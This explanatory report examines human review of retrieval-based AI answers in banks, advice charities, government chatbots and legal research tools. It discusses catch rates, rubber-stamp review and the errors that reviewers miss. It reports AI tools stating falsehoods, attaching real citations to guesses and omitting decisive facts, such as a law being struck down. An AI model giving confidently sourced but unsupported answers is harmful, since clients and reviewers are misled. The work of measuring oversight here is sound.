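# Human review of retrieval-based AI answers in client services: when it catches errors and when it is a rubber stamp

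## How is a retrieval-based answer made, and what does reviewing it mean?

To produce a retrieval-based answer, a search step fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model writes a reply from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Banks, law firms, consultancies, advice charities and clinics use it to answer clients' questions. Often, a reviewer approves, edits or rejects the model's draft before anything reaches the client.

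Firms use retrieval because a model on its own is limited to the information in its training data. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves out a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news. Retrieval gives the model the relevant text when a question is asked. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI research tools for lawyers, compares this to working with the book open instead of closed. As in an open-book exam, the answer can still be wrong.

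### From a question to a draft

In an invented example, Mrs Hale writes to her bank to ask what it will cost to withdraw £5,000 early from the three-year savings account she opened in 2024. The account pays 4% a year. Under its 2026 terms, the bank charges 90 days' interest for an early withdrawal, which would be about £49. But the 2024 terms still govern her account, and under those the charge is 180 days' interest, or about £99.

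Long before she writes, software has cut the bank's documents into passages and indexed them. The crude method cuts at a fixed length with some overlap, which Tang and colleagues note can split a text mid-thought. Suppose the fee is in clause 14 of the 2026 terms, and page one limits those terms to accounts opened from January 2026. If the cut puts these in separate passages, the fee passage doesn't show whom the fee applies to. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public from British government web pages, partly remedies this. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it splits pages by section and gives the model each passage together with the page's description and the headings above it.

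Next, the system turns the question into a search. Clients seldom use the wording of the documents, so many systems rewrite the question, add terms to it or break it into parts. Tang and colleagues observe that after a bad rewrite the system still returns an answer, but a weaker one, with no trace of where the loss occurred. If the system rewrites Mrs Hale's message as "early withdrawal charge fixed-term savings", the search omits the year 2024, and the reviewer will see a fluent draft with no sign that the date was dropped.

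The search usually comes in two kinds. Keyword search matches exact words, which suits product names and reference codes but misses paraphrase. Dense search compares numerical representations of meaning, so it can connect "take out" with "withdrawal". Many systems run both and merge the rankings, since they fail in different cases. A second ranking step then sorts the candidates more carefully and keeps the best few. In GOV.UK Chat, this step gives extra weight to more current material. At the bank, the same rule would rank the 2026 terms above the 2024 terms, which is what the bank wants for most new customers but produces the error in Mrs Hale's case.

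The program then places the top passages in the model's prompt along with the question. The model writes, "An early withdrawal of £5,000 will cost you 90 days' interest, about £49," and adds a link to clause 14 of the 2026 terms. Some systems restrict which passages the model can link to. *AquiLLM* (2026) describes a tool for searching scientific documents in which a citation may point only to a passage that the search returned. Clicking the citation opens the original document with the passage highlighted.

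In that process, a designer has fixed the order of the steps. In "agentic" systems, the model determines at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. An agent might detect the 2024 date and search again for the older terms. It might also stop before that second search, and the reviewer would receive much the same draft about the £49.

The draft now reaches a bank employee, who can approve, edit or block it. Real deployments place the reviewer at different points. *Introducing Caddy* describes an assistant for customer-service staff in which a supervisor approves or rejects each answer before the staff member sees it.

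### Existence, support and fit

"Checking the draft" can mean three rather different jobs.

The quickest form of review is to check that the cited source exists, since the AI may have invented it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) mentions the 2023 case in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. A database lookup catches most invented sources, and a system with AquiLLM's rule should rarely produce them.

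Checking that a source supports a sentence takes longer than checking that the source exists, because someone has to read it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations from AI agents that search biomedical databases. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper, but an AI model judged that 15.9% of the rest did not support the claim. A second model, from a different family, put the figure at 10.6%. One statement about vaccine efficacy linked to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. No human reviewer took part, so the study does not show how often people would catch these errors. But a reviewer who only confirms that each link leads to a real paper has not ruled out the more common fault, which is a real paper that does not support the claim.

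Support is also hard to judge when the source is nearly right. Verma took real legal citations, corrupted some of them, and had fourteen configurations of AI models compare each with the text it cited. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when he had swapped in an unrelated case, but only 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs when he had changed just the page number within the same case. They tended to accept a page because its topic matched. Lawyers may do better or worse than the models, but they seem capable of the same mistake.

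The third check is fit, or whether the answer is right for this client. Mrs Hale's draft passes the other two checks because clause 14 exists and does set the charge at 90 days' interest. The answer is still wrong, and she will find that out when the bank takes £99. Nothing on the cited page points to the error. To catch it, the reviewer has to go back to her message or her account record, notice the year and know that the older terms still apply.

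This is the difference between a grounded answer and a correct one. In the usual computer science sense, an answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, whether or not they were the right passages to retrieve. Magesh and colleagues use a stricter, legal sense, under which an answer must rest on the law that governs the question. They give a real example similar to Mrs Hale's fee. A legal research tool relied on a genuine decision that no court had overturned, but took from it a description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer was wrong even though the link worked and the text was there. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

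An answer can also be correct when its citation is wrong. A model might tell Mrs Hale the correct fee, £99, but cite the mortgage fee list. A reviewer who knows the fee would be tempted to approve the answer, and Mrs Hale would be given a source that doesn't support it.

Evaluations of these systems often do not test fit. The Government Digital Service scores groundedness, factual accuracy and completeness separately, but it tests accuracy against GOV.UK's own pages. That is reasonable for a service that gives general guidance and handles requests for advice as a separate category. Magesh and colleagues count a partly correct answer as correct if it contains nothing false. By that standard, "early withdrawals carry a charge" would pass, even though it would not answer Mrs Hale's question. A bank that answers a question about her own account needs a higher standard than either of these.

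### Counting what gets through

To count errors, we first have to define them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, defines a defect as whatever the owner of the task would send back. An independent auditor looks for defects after the work is finished, without knowing whether the worker used AI. By this definition, the wrong fee in Mrs Hale's letter is a defect, but a clumsy sentence probably isn't.

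The error rate, *q*, is the share of drafts that contain an error that matters. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of those wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects or stops. An edit counts as a catch only if it removes the error: a reviewer who warms up the greeting and leaves the £49 in place has edited the draft and missed the mistake. Whatever the reviewer misses is an escaped error, and the rate of escaped errors is

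*q*(1 − *h*).

Suppose 5% of the bank's drafts are wrong and its reviewers catch half of them. Out of 2,000 drafts, 100 are wrong and 50 of those reach clients, which is an escaped-error rate of 2.5%, or 0.05 × (1 − 0.5). A bank with a model half as error-prone and no reviewers would have the same rate. So would a bank whose model is wrong a quarter of the time and whose reviewers catch 90% of its errors. The escaped-error rate measures what clients experience, but a manager can't tell from it alone whether to fix the model or the review.

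Lijo uses the same formula, with a catch rate that depends on the minutes spent checking, and states his assumption that repaired drafts are correct. But reviewers can also introduce errors. If they needlessly rewrite 10% of the correct drafts, and one rewrite in twenty introduces a mistake, about 0.5% of all answers go out wrong as a result, on top of the 2.5%. The formula gives escaped errors as a share of all drafts. If the bank withholds the drafts its reviewers stop, instead of correcting and sending them, the share of errors among the answers clients receive is slightly higher.

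Those needless rewrites are false alarms, in which the reviewer rejects or changes a correct draft for no good reason. They matter because anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion. It proposes placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones and scoring whether people leave the true ones alone.

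Both measures come from signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for human oversight of AI in general. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong drafts from right ones, from their response bias, which is how readily they flag a draft given the same evidence. Telling reviewers to be stricter changes their response bias, so they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, without getting better at telling wrong drafts from right ones.

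How readily should a reviewer raise a flag, then? *Measuring the Human Contribution* gives the textbook rule. The reviewer should flag a draft when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a right one, where

β = [(1 − *q*) / *q*] × [stakes of judging a right draft / stakes of judging a wrong draft].

With 5% wrong drafts, the first factor is 19. If the stakes are equal for wrong and correct drafts, a faint doubt isn't enough to justify a flag. If the stakes are 19 times as high for a wrong draft, β falls to 1, and the reviewer should flag the draft as soon as the evidence points towards an error. Nobody at a bank calculates this for each draft, but the rule shows why a good reviewer of a good system approves most drafts.

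### What makes a review a rubber stamp

In ordinary speech a rubber stamp is an approval without thought, and regulators use the term in roughly that way. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a March 2026 draft from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, sets out what counts as "meaningful" human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The person should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system and its limits, and consider the relevant data every time. The rules cover significant decisions about people, so many client answers fall outside them. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiting manager trained to review every score only glances at the candidates the software has marked red, then rejects them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*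 (2025) similarly reasons that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

These tests cover the reviewer's authority and conduct, so they can identify a review that was never going to change anything, but they can't show that a review catches errors. A trained employee with full authority, who reads every draft and opens every link, could satisfy most of the ICO's list and still send Mrs Hale the £49.

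Defining a rubber stamp by its results is more useful for measurement. A review is a rubber stamp if a wrong draft is nearly as likely to be approved as a right one, which means the catch rate is about the same as the false-alarm rate. By this definition, a reviewer who stops one draft in twenty at random is also a rubber stamp, because the drafts they stop are no more likely to be wrong than the ones they approve.

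The approval rate can't reveal this, because good drafts ought to pass. Here are three reviewers who each receive the same 2,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong, and who correct every error they stop:

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts stopped | Right drafts stopped | Approval rate | Wrong answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 of 100 | 0 of 1,900 | 95% | 0 |
| Finds half the errors | 50 of 100 | 50 of 1,900 | 95% | 50 (2.5%) |
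| Stops one draft in twenty at random | 5 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 95% | 95 (4.75%) |

A manager who sees only the approval rate cannot tell whether reviewers are catching errors or rubber-stamping answers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, argues that overloaded institutions drift into rubber-stamping unnoticed, because reviewers keep approving output and reporting their throughput as before, and everything appears to work from outside.

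An approval rate becomes informative once the firm also knows the error rate, *q*. If 100 of 2,000 drafts are wrong (5%) and reviewers pass 99% of the drafts unchanged, they have changed or stopped only 20, so at least 80 wrong drafts went out. The firm can't get *q* from a log of approvals.

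## Where do firms put the human reviewer?

A bank that wants a person to check its AI's drafts must decide who does it and when, and this determines what the reviewer can know. For example, the employee who handles Mrs Hale's message can see that she opened her account in 2024, but may not know that the 2024 terms still apply to it. A savings specialist in another office knows those terms well but isn't familiar with Mrs Hale or her account.

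Firms use five main arrangements:

| Who checks, and when | What the reviewer knows | Time available | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser who asked, before replying | The client, but perhaps not the rules | As long as the client will wait | Edit the draft, drop it, search again or ask a colleague |
| A second person, for every draft | The rules, and whatever the adviser typed about the client | Minutes | Approve, edit or reject |
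| A second person, for flagged drafts only | The rules, and whatever the adviser typed about the client | Minutes, with fewer drafts to read | Approve, edit or reject the drafts that were flagged |
| An auditor, for a sample after sending | Whatever is on file | Hours or days | Correct the answer afterwards and report faults in the system |
| Testers, before launch | The test questions, but no actual client | Weeks or months | Change the system or delay its launch |

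Morgan Stanley, Citizens Advice, the Money Advice Trust and the UK government have published figures on their own systems, sometimes through a supplier. The figures cover usage, speed, accuracy and how many drafts people were willing to approve. They don't include a catch rate, because they don't measure how many wrong drafts the reviewers let through. None of these organisations is a law firm or an insurer.

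### When the person who asked is the only check

In September 2023, Morgan Stanley launched AI @ Morgan Stanley Assistant, a chatbot that searches about 100,000 internal documents, including policies and procedures, for its financial advisers. An adviser types a question, reads the answer and decides what to tell the client. Sal Cucchiara, who runs technology for the bank's wealth management business, told ThinkAdvisor that the Assistant uses only the bank's own material, so that nothing the model learned from the internet can interfere with the bank's policies. Atul Dalmia, the business's chief analytics officer, says in CDO Magazine's *98% of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management Advisors Use Its AI Chatbot* (2025) that staff can also trace where content came from.

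People mostly ask about things they don't know, which makes it harder for them to catch errors. Cucchiara sees the Assistant as particularly helpful to new advisers, who can ask it how to do something and get an answer right away. But new advisers have little to compare that answer with. They can open the source, confirm that it supports the draft, and still not realise that the bank replaced the procedure last month.

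An expert who puts the question to the AI is in a better position to review the answer. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), by the digital agency dxw, describes a three-month experiment at England's Department for Education, where a central team of specialists answers policy questions from regional officers. The agency worked with the department to build two AI agents that answered from the team's guidance documents. The specialists first commented on the agents' answers to old queries. They then used an improved version of the agents on live queries for two weeks and kept diaries.

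The agent could not handle questions that depended on local circumstances, but it was good at finding the parts of the national guidance that specialists needed to apply their local knowledge. dxw concludes that such a tool suits users who can recognise an inaccurate answer and reword a badly put question before the AI sees it. These users need the tool least, but it still saves them time searching the guidance. This is the supplier's own account, and it does not include a count of the errors the specialists found.

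In Los Angeles, *Helping the Helpers* used a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot to evaluate a chatbot that summarises benefits manuals in plain language for caseworkers. The chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. That is good for claimants, but it doesn't show that the caseworkers checked the chatbot's answers. Their accuracy would also have risen if they had copied every answer from a chatbot that was right more often than they were.

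Morgan Stanley relies on testing as well as on the adviser's review. OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* reports that the bank tests every AI use before release, with advisers and prompt engineers grading answers for accuracy and coherence. The bank also runs a set of sample questions through the system every day to find new weaknesses. These tests should lower the error rate, *q*, before any adviser sees a draft. However, OpenAI supplies the model, and the results it gives are about adoption. Over 98% of adviser teams use the Assistant, and "access to documents" has risen from 20% to 80%. These figures don't show whether advisers check the sources.

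### When the reviewer was in the conversation

Morgan Stanley's other tool, Debrief, launched in mid-2024. It records a client meeting with the client's consent, summarises it and drafts a follow-up email, which the adviser edits and sends. Dalmia told CDO Magazine that an adviser has to validate Debrief's output before it goes to a client. Clinicians edit and send AI-drafted replies to patients in much the same way.

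Debrief, like the Assistant, relies on one adviser to review its output, with no second check. But Debrief works from a conversation the adviser took part in, while the Assistant works from a document search. If Debrief's email says the client agreed to move $50,000 into bonds and the client actually said $15,000, the adviser can notice the error from memory. An adviser reviewing the Assistant's draft may have no such memory to compare it with.

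The Money Advice Trust, the charity behind the UK's National Debtline, has published much more about what advisers find when they check drafts of this kind. After a call, the charity sends the client a letter confirming the advice. Its existing letters are automated and fairly generic, so it had an AI model write personal ones from the call transcript and the client's record. The model also had a "gold standard" letter, guidelines from the financial regulator and a set of quality standards to work from. Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) reports two pilots with 20 advisers each. For every letter, the advisers answered four questions, including whether it correctly replayed the advice they had given:

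| Fault that advisers reported | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice not correctly replayed | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Something missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Something included that should not have been | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Inaccurate or confusing wording | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| None of these | 34.6% | 46.2% |

The charity's headline figures are more positive. Joseph (2026), its director of strategy and transformation, writes in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that over 45% of the letters were ready to send and a further 47% needed only minimal edits, taking less than two to three minutes.

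Some of the "minimal edits" must have corrected wrong debt advice, not just punctuation and tone. The advisers also gave each letter a colour: green for ready, amber for a quick edit, and red for unsuitable even with one. They rated only 7.3% red. The charity gives a single set of colour ratings, apparently for the second pilot, in which 18.9% of letters got the advice wrong. Even if every red letter was among those, another 11.6%, or about 43 letters, misreported the advice and were still rated amber or green. An adviser who skipped the two-minute edit on one of those letters would have sent the client a serious mistake.

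Advisers also rated 48.1% of letters green, although they had found only 46.2% free of faults. A few letters therefore passed as ready with a fault the adviser had just written down. These faults may have been trivial.

The 18.9% is the closest figure the charity has to an error rate, and it depends on what the advisers noticed. They knew what they had said on the call, had specific questions to answer, and knew they were testing the tool. A busy adviser with many letters to clear has only the first of these advantages. The charity has not settled how review will work in normal service. Joseph says that outputs "must always be reviewed", but the only commitment in the pilot report is to "some level of human oversight", and its open questions include "How good is good enough?"

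### A supervisor for every draft

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, advises people on issues such as benefits, debt and housing. Its trainee advisers used to message a supervisor whenever they needed help with a case. As demand grew, supervisors fell behind and clients waited. The local charity for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford responded by introducing Caddy, an assistant that drafts the answer for the supervisor to check.

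Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice told the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, in *Building Caddy*, that the first prototype of Caddy took about four weeks. A sturdier version took about a year, with people working on it roughly two days a week. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government unit that builds AI tools for public services, developed it so that other organisations could use it. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*, the two bodies started with two centres in Greater Manchester.

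UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* confirms that i.AI kept the prototype's rule of passing every draft to a supervisor. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* sets out how this worked during the pilot:

1. An adviser types a question about a client's problem into the office chat software.
2. Caddy searches two trusted sources, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts a reply with links.
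3. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any edits in a text box, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down.
4. If the supervisor approves, the adviser receives the answer along with the supervisor's additions, and explains it to the client.

According to *Introducing Caddy*, if the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser gets the supervisor's comments instead. The adviser never sees the rejected text, so it can't influence what they tell the client.

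With Caddy, a supervisor who knows the rules and an adviser who has spoken to the client both stand between the model and the client. The adviser can still notice that an approved answer doesn't suit the client, but the supervisor depends on what the adviser typed. If a question about benefits leaves out that the client lives with a partner, Caddy may draft an answer that is right for a single person, and the supervisor has no reason to reject it. Vague questions did produce poorer drafts in the pilot, and Citizens Advice considered training advisers to ask better questions and having Caddy ask follow-up questions.

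The supervisor also has little time to check each draft. According to *Caddy*, a project summary covering the work of i.AI and its partners, a draft took about four minutes to generate, check and return, so the check itself must usually have taken less than that. Sky News' *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) notes that under the old system advisers had put callers on hold while they consulted colleagues and searched documents, so a client was probably on the line for some of those four minutes.

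At the SCVO event, someone asked Pearson whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and the money would be better spent on training. He called the step a crucial safeguard against AI errors. He also said that immigration advice in the UK requires accreditation, and that Caddy could comply because an accredited organisation's supervisor validated each response, which meant Caddy itself did not give advice. This regulatory reason would hold even if the supervisor caught almost no errors, so a firm can need a reviewer for accreditation without ever finding out whether the reviewer is effective.

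### What the Caddy trial measured

i.AI and Citizens Advice tested Caddy in a randomised trial that compared advisers who had it with a control group who did not. The results come from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy. The *Caddy* summary gives three main findings:

- 80% of responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revisions.
- Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in the advice they gave.
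- They were 1.5 times more likely to resolve the client's issue.

UKAuthority reports the last finding more carefully, stating that advisers were 1.5 times more likely to *say* that they could resolve it. An adviser who confidently passes on a wrong answer would count as a success on both of the last two measures. Neither account gives the number of advisers or explains how the trial assigned them to groups. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) reports that people in control groups in the unit's trials have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool being tested. If that happened with Caddy, the real benefits would be larger than those measured.

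The 80% is the share of Caddy's drafts that supervisors were content with. Stanford Law School takes it to be the share of answers that were correct, but it would include a draft based on last year's benefit rates if a supervisor approved it. The other 20% isn't an error rate either, since a supervisor might revise a correct draft to add a phone number.

For questions about review, the larger gap is that the trial can't show how much of the help came from the supervisor's check. Advisers in one group had Caddy and a supervisor checking it, and advisers in the other had no Caddy, so the trial can show only that the whole package helped. Measuring the check's contribution would take a third group, whose advisers used Caddy's drafts unchecked.

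The reported time savings vary, perhaps because people measured different things. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four, which it calls a 50% drop, though it is 60%. Sky News reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. All of these figures trace back to Citizens Advice or i.AI. They all show that Caddy was faster, and that much seems safe to believe.

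### From every draft to some drafts

Caddy was meant to relieve supervisors, but they remained a bottleneck because they had to review every draft. Some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice began exploring this for experienced staff. It also hoped to build a bank of fully vetted answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's approval, and perhaps later a chatbot for clients with simple legal questions. Pearson said in March 2025 that automation was planned for answers that were consistently correct.

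By September 2026, i.AI's overview of its tools, *Building better frontline services*, no longer mentioned a supervisor for every draft. It said that Caddy "routes responses for human checks when needed" and was in over 40 local offices, with more than 70 others on the waiting list. *Seeing the System*, a study of Caddy by Macleod and Austin, lists supervisors who "review exceptions" and advisers who "authorise outputs" among the people who shape AI-supported advice. Austin is affiliated with the charity that created Caddy, so "review exceptions" probably reflects how it works now. Supervisors still check drafts, but apparently only some of them, and i.AI doesn't explain what triggers a check.

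This change is bigger than the wording suggests, because the adviser who asked is now the only check on a draft that isn't flagged, as at Morgan Stanley. Caddy's original users were trainees who asked because they were stuck. The trial results came from the version in which a supervisor saw every draft, so they may not hold for the newer one. i.AI also reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, but this measures how much they like the tool, so it isn't an improvement on the trial's 80%.

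Selective review does have something going for it. A supervisor who sees one draft in five can spend five times as long on each. The catch is that the overall catch rate now depends on the flag as well as on the supervisor:

*h* = share of wrong drafts that the flag picks out × share of those that the supervisor catches.

If a system flags 60% of the wrong drafts for review and an unhurried supervisor catches 90% of those, the overall catch rate is 54%. A rushed supervisor who sees every draft and catches 60% of the errors would do slightly better. Advisers might catch some of the unflagged errors themselves, which would raise the 54% figure, though nobody has published how often they do.

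Like the ICO, Macleod and Austin want a reviewer to have real authority and to understand the system's limits. They also want the reviewer to be able to see the sources and their dates and to escalate a doubt, and they want a record of what the reviewer saw and did. Without these, they warn, the reviewer may have responsibility without control. For advisers who now approve their own answers, the power to escalate probably matters most. A trainee who doubts an unflagged draft needs an easy way to show it to a supervisor.

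### Checking a sample, or testing beforehand

Some organisations check a few outputs after people have already used them. The UK Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum decisions, one that summarises cases and one that searches policy. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, found that subject experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. It also found no quality check on the text from the policy search tool, which is the closer of the two to a retrieval-based answer. These tools inform officials' decisions about claimants rather than advice to clients, but a firm that samples its letters after posting them would likewise miss errors in the ones it didn't check.

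Suppose such a firm sends 10,000 letters and 1,000 of them are wrong. A random 0.3% sample contains 30 letters, about three of them wrong. The auditor has time to check each one thoroughly, pulling the client's file and calling a specialist. But even if the auditor catches all three, about 997 wrong letters go uncorrected unless somebody complains, so a sample this small gives an individual client almost no protection.

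The organisation can still learn from sampling. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office's sampling found higher error rates in the summaries than its pilot had. Without the sampling, the department would have had only the pilot's lower error rates to rely on.

GOV.UK Chat has no human reviewer. The government launched it in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026 and promised instant answers, according to the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. In testing, answers took an average of 10.7 seconds. The volume of questions explains why no official checks the answers before users see them. The two pilots received about 26,000 questions, which at Caddy's four minutes each would have taken more than 1,700 hours, or around a year's work for one person.

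Quality therefore depends mainly on the work done before launch. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a website pilot with 10,136 users and an app pilot with 641. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the first and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the second, using subject experts and automated tools. Government Digital Service puts the chatbot's accuracy at 90%, but a smaller outside test of tax questions, reported in Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, suggested it was less reliable.

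Software does some checking while the service runs. In the pilots, safety guardrails blocked all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into harmful replies. The guardrails also limit the chatbot's speed. The team would like to show the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but would first have to redesign some of the guardrails.

That leaves users to review the answers. One of the three messages they see when they start is a reminder to double-check the answers, and each answer includes links for doing so. Users know their own circumstances better than any adviser could, which ought to help them judge whether an answer fits, but many are asking because they don't know the rules. A parent may not realise that a partner's income affects the childcare they can claim, and so doesn't mention it or look for it on the linked page. GOV.UK Chat now responds to ambiguous queries with a clarifying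 question, but it has no access to users' records, and at the time of the pilots it couldn't transfer users to an adviser who did. The Government Digital Service is working on that handover, but until it is available, anyone who doubts an answer has to ring a helpline and start again.

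## What errors are left for the reviewer to find?

Each step in producing a retrieval-based answer can add its own kind of error. A careful reader can notice some of them in the draft itself. Others show up only if the reviewer opens the source, searches beyond the supplied sources or asks the client. The table gives an invented example of each from a bank like Mrs Hale's:

| Where it starts | Error | Example | What the reviewer must do to notice it |
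|---|---|---|---|
| The client's question | A fact that matters is missing | The client doesn't mention that her account is joint, so the draft leaves out the second signature | Ask the client or check her record |
| The document collection | A document is missing or outdated | The bank raised a fee on Monday, but the collection still holds last month's price list | Search beyond the supplied sources |
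| Search | The wrong passage comes back | A question about withdrawing savings early brings up the charge for repaying a loan early | Open the source |
| Search | The passage covers another product or jurisdiction | A client in Jersey gets the rules for accounts held in England | Open the source, then check the client's record or ask her |
| Writing | The model misreads the passage | The clause allows one free withdrawal a year, which becomes one a month in the draft | Open the source |
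| Writing | A real citation doesn't support the claim | The draft gives a transfer limit and links to a page about lost cards | Open the source |
| Writing | The model omits an exception | The draft gives the early-withdrawal charge but not the waiver for bereaved customers | Read the whole source, then search beyond it |
| Writing | The model guesses when it should have declined | No document covers transfers to Peru, but the draft gives a delivery time of three days | Read the draft for claims without a citation, and open any source it does cite |

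### Errors that the cited source reveals

Even when the search finds the right document, the model can misstate its contents. Magesh and colleagues give several examples in their study of legal research tools. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a US Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, although the Court had held the opposite. In a dispute over the online game Second Life, the same tool credited the court with recognising players' full intellectual property rights in what they made. The court had only described an announcement by Linden, the company behind the game.

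A reviewer has a fair chance of catching these errors because the contradiction is on the page the draft links to. But the phrase about intellectual property does appear in the Second Life judgment, so a reviewer who searches the page for it will find a match and may stop there. To catch the error, they have to read enough of the surrounding text to see who was speaking.

Magesh and colleagues suggest that when a special rule applies to a client, a model may give the general rule instead of the one in the passage it has just received, because its training data contained far more text about the general rule. A bank with an unusual savings product should probably expect the same problem, since the training data will include thousands of descriptions of ordinary accounts.

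A tool can also attach a real source to a guess. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named and linked to a real case, but a different judge had written the opinion. A search that ranks passages can always return a top result, even when nothing in the collection answers the question. The tool should have said it could not find such a judge, but the reviewer would have received what looked like a normal, sourced answer. In this case, opening the link would have shown another judge's name.

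### Errors that the cited source hides

A wrong source is harder to notice when its text fits the question. Magesh and colleagues point out that most retrieval systems match text, while the law that applies also depends on place, date and special conditions. Financial products have the same problem. Mrs Hale's 2024 terms and the 2026 terms may share nearly every word except the date and the charge, so a search based on similarity has little basis for choosing between them.

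Omissions are even harder to find. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and it cited *Byrd v. State*. The judgment sets out that law but also strikes it down, which the answer didn't mention. A reviewer checking the description against the judgment would have found that the judgment supported it.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave no sentence in the draft to check. Reviewers naturally start with a sentence in the draft and look for support in the source. To find an omission, they have to read the source and ask what the draft should have included. That takes longer, and it works only if the missing fact is in the source. If the bank's waiver for bereaved customers is in a separate policy, the reviewer must know to look for it. If nobody added that policy to the collection, even a fresh search will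 find nothing, and the draft will look exactly as it would if no waiver existed.

A user who opens every link under a GOV.UK Chat answer can't tell whether a page outside the chatbot's collection would have changed it. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, the British government's October 2025 transparency record for the chatbot, describes how the team filters over 700,000 pages down to about 100,000 before the chatbot can search them. The filter removes whole documents that are likely to contain personal data, along with content that doesn't suit a chatbot. The remaining pages are split into roughly 700,000 passages, and the model sees a handful of these for each question. There are good reasons for the filter, and many of the removed pages may be useless for answering questions.

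Outdated pages are easier for the operator to prevent. The chatbot's search index updates whenever someone publishes or changes a page on GOV.UK. A firm that relies on staff to upload new documents by hand lacks this protection, and its reviewers will need to check current rules outside the AI's document collection.

Work on other kinds of AI drafts suggests that omissions are common and may be hard to reduce. The Money Advice Trust ran two pilots of AI-written letters. The share of letters that misreported the advice fell between the first pilot and the second, but the share that left something out didn't.

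Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports a similar result from the Yale School of Medicine, where first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI-generated drafts. The AI drafts often left out important details, including how long symptoms had lasted. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, but they were trainees and had already written their own version to compare with the AI's. A supervisor reading an answer from a document search usually has no other version to compare it with.

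Some omissions are easier to find. If a client asks about both the charge and the time limit, and the draft covers only the charge, the reviewer can notice the gap by comparing the draft with the question. Omissions are hard to notice when neither the question nor the draft mentions the missing fact.

### Error rates in legal research

The Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues was the first preregistered evaluation of commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. The researchers fixed their questions and plan before running the test. They put 202 questions to three products between March and May 2024 and graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as "hallucinated" if it made a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supports a statement.

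By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general model that had no documents to search. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions, compared with about 42% for Westlaw and 19% for Ask Practical Law AI.

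Ask Practical Law AI scored low largely because 62% of its responses were incomplete, such as refusals and answers without citations. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it lacked many of the documents it needed. Even when it gave a complete answer, it was wrong nearly as often as it was right.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer takes longer to check and has more places for an error, so an error rate per answer makes Westlaw look worse than a rate per sentence would. But the rate per answer is the relevant one for a reviewer who must approve or reject the whole draft.

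These figures don't give the error rate, *q*, for a law firm's ordinary work, because the test included 70 questions that depended on jurisdiction or recent changes in the law, and 22 that rested on a false premise, such as whether a pedestrian can steal sunlight from a solar panel. A firm with simpler questions might see fewer errors. But the trick questions don't explain the results, because the tools were most accurate on false premises and still hallucinated often on general questions, including ones from bar exam preparation.

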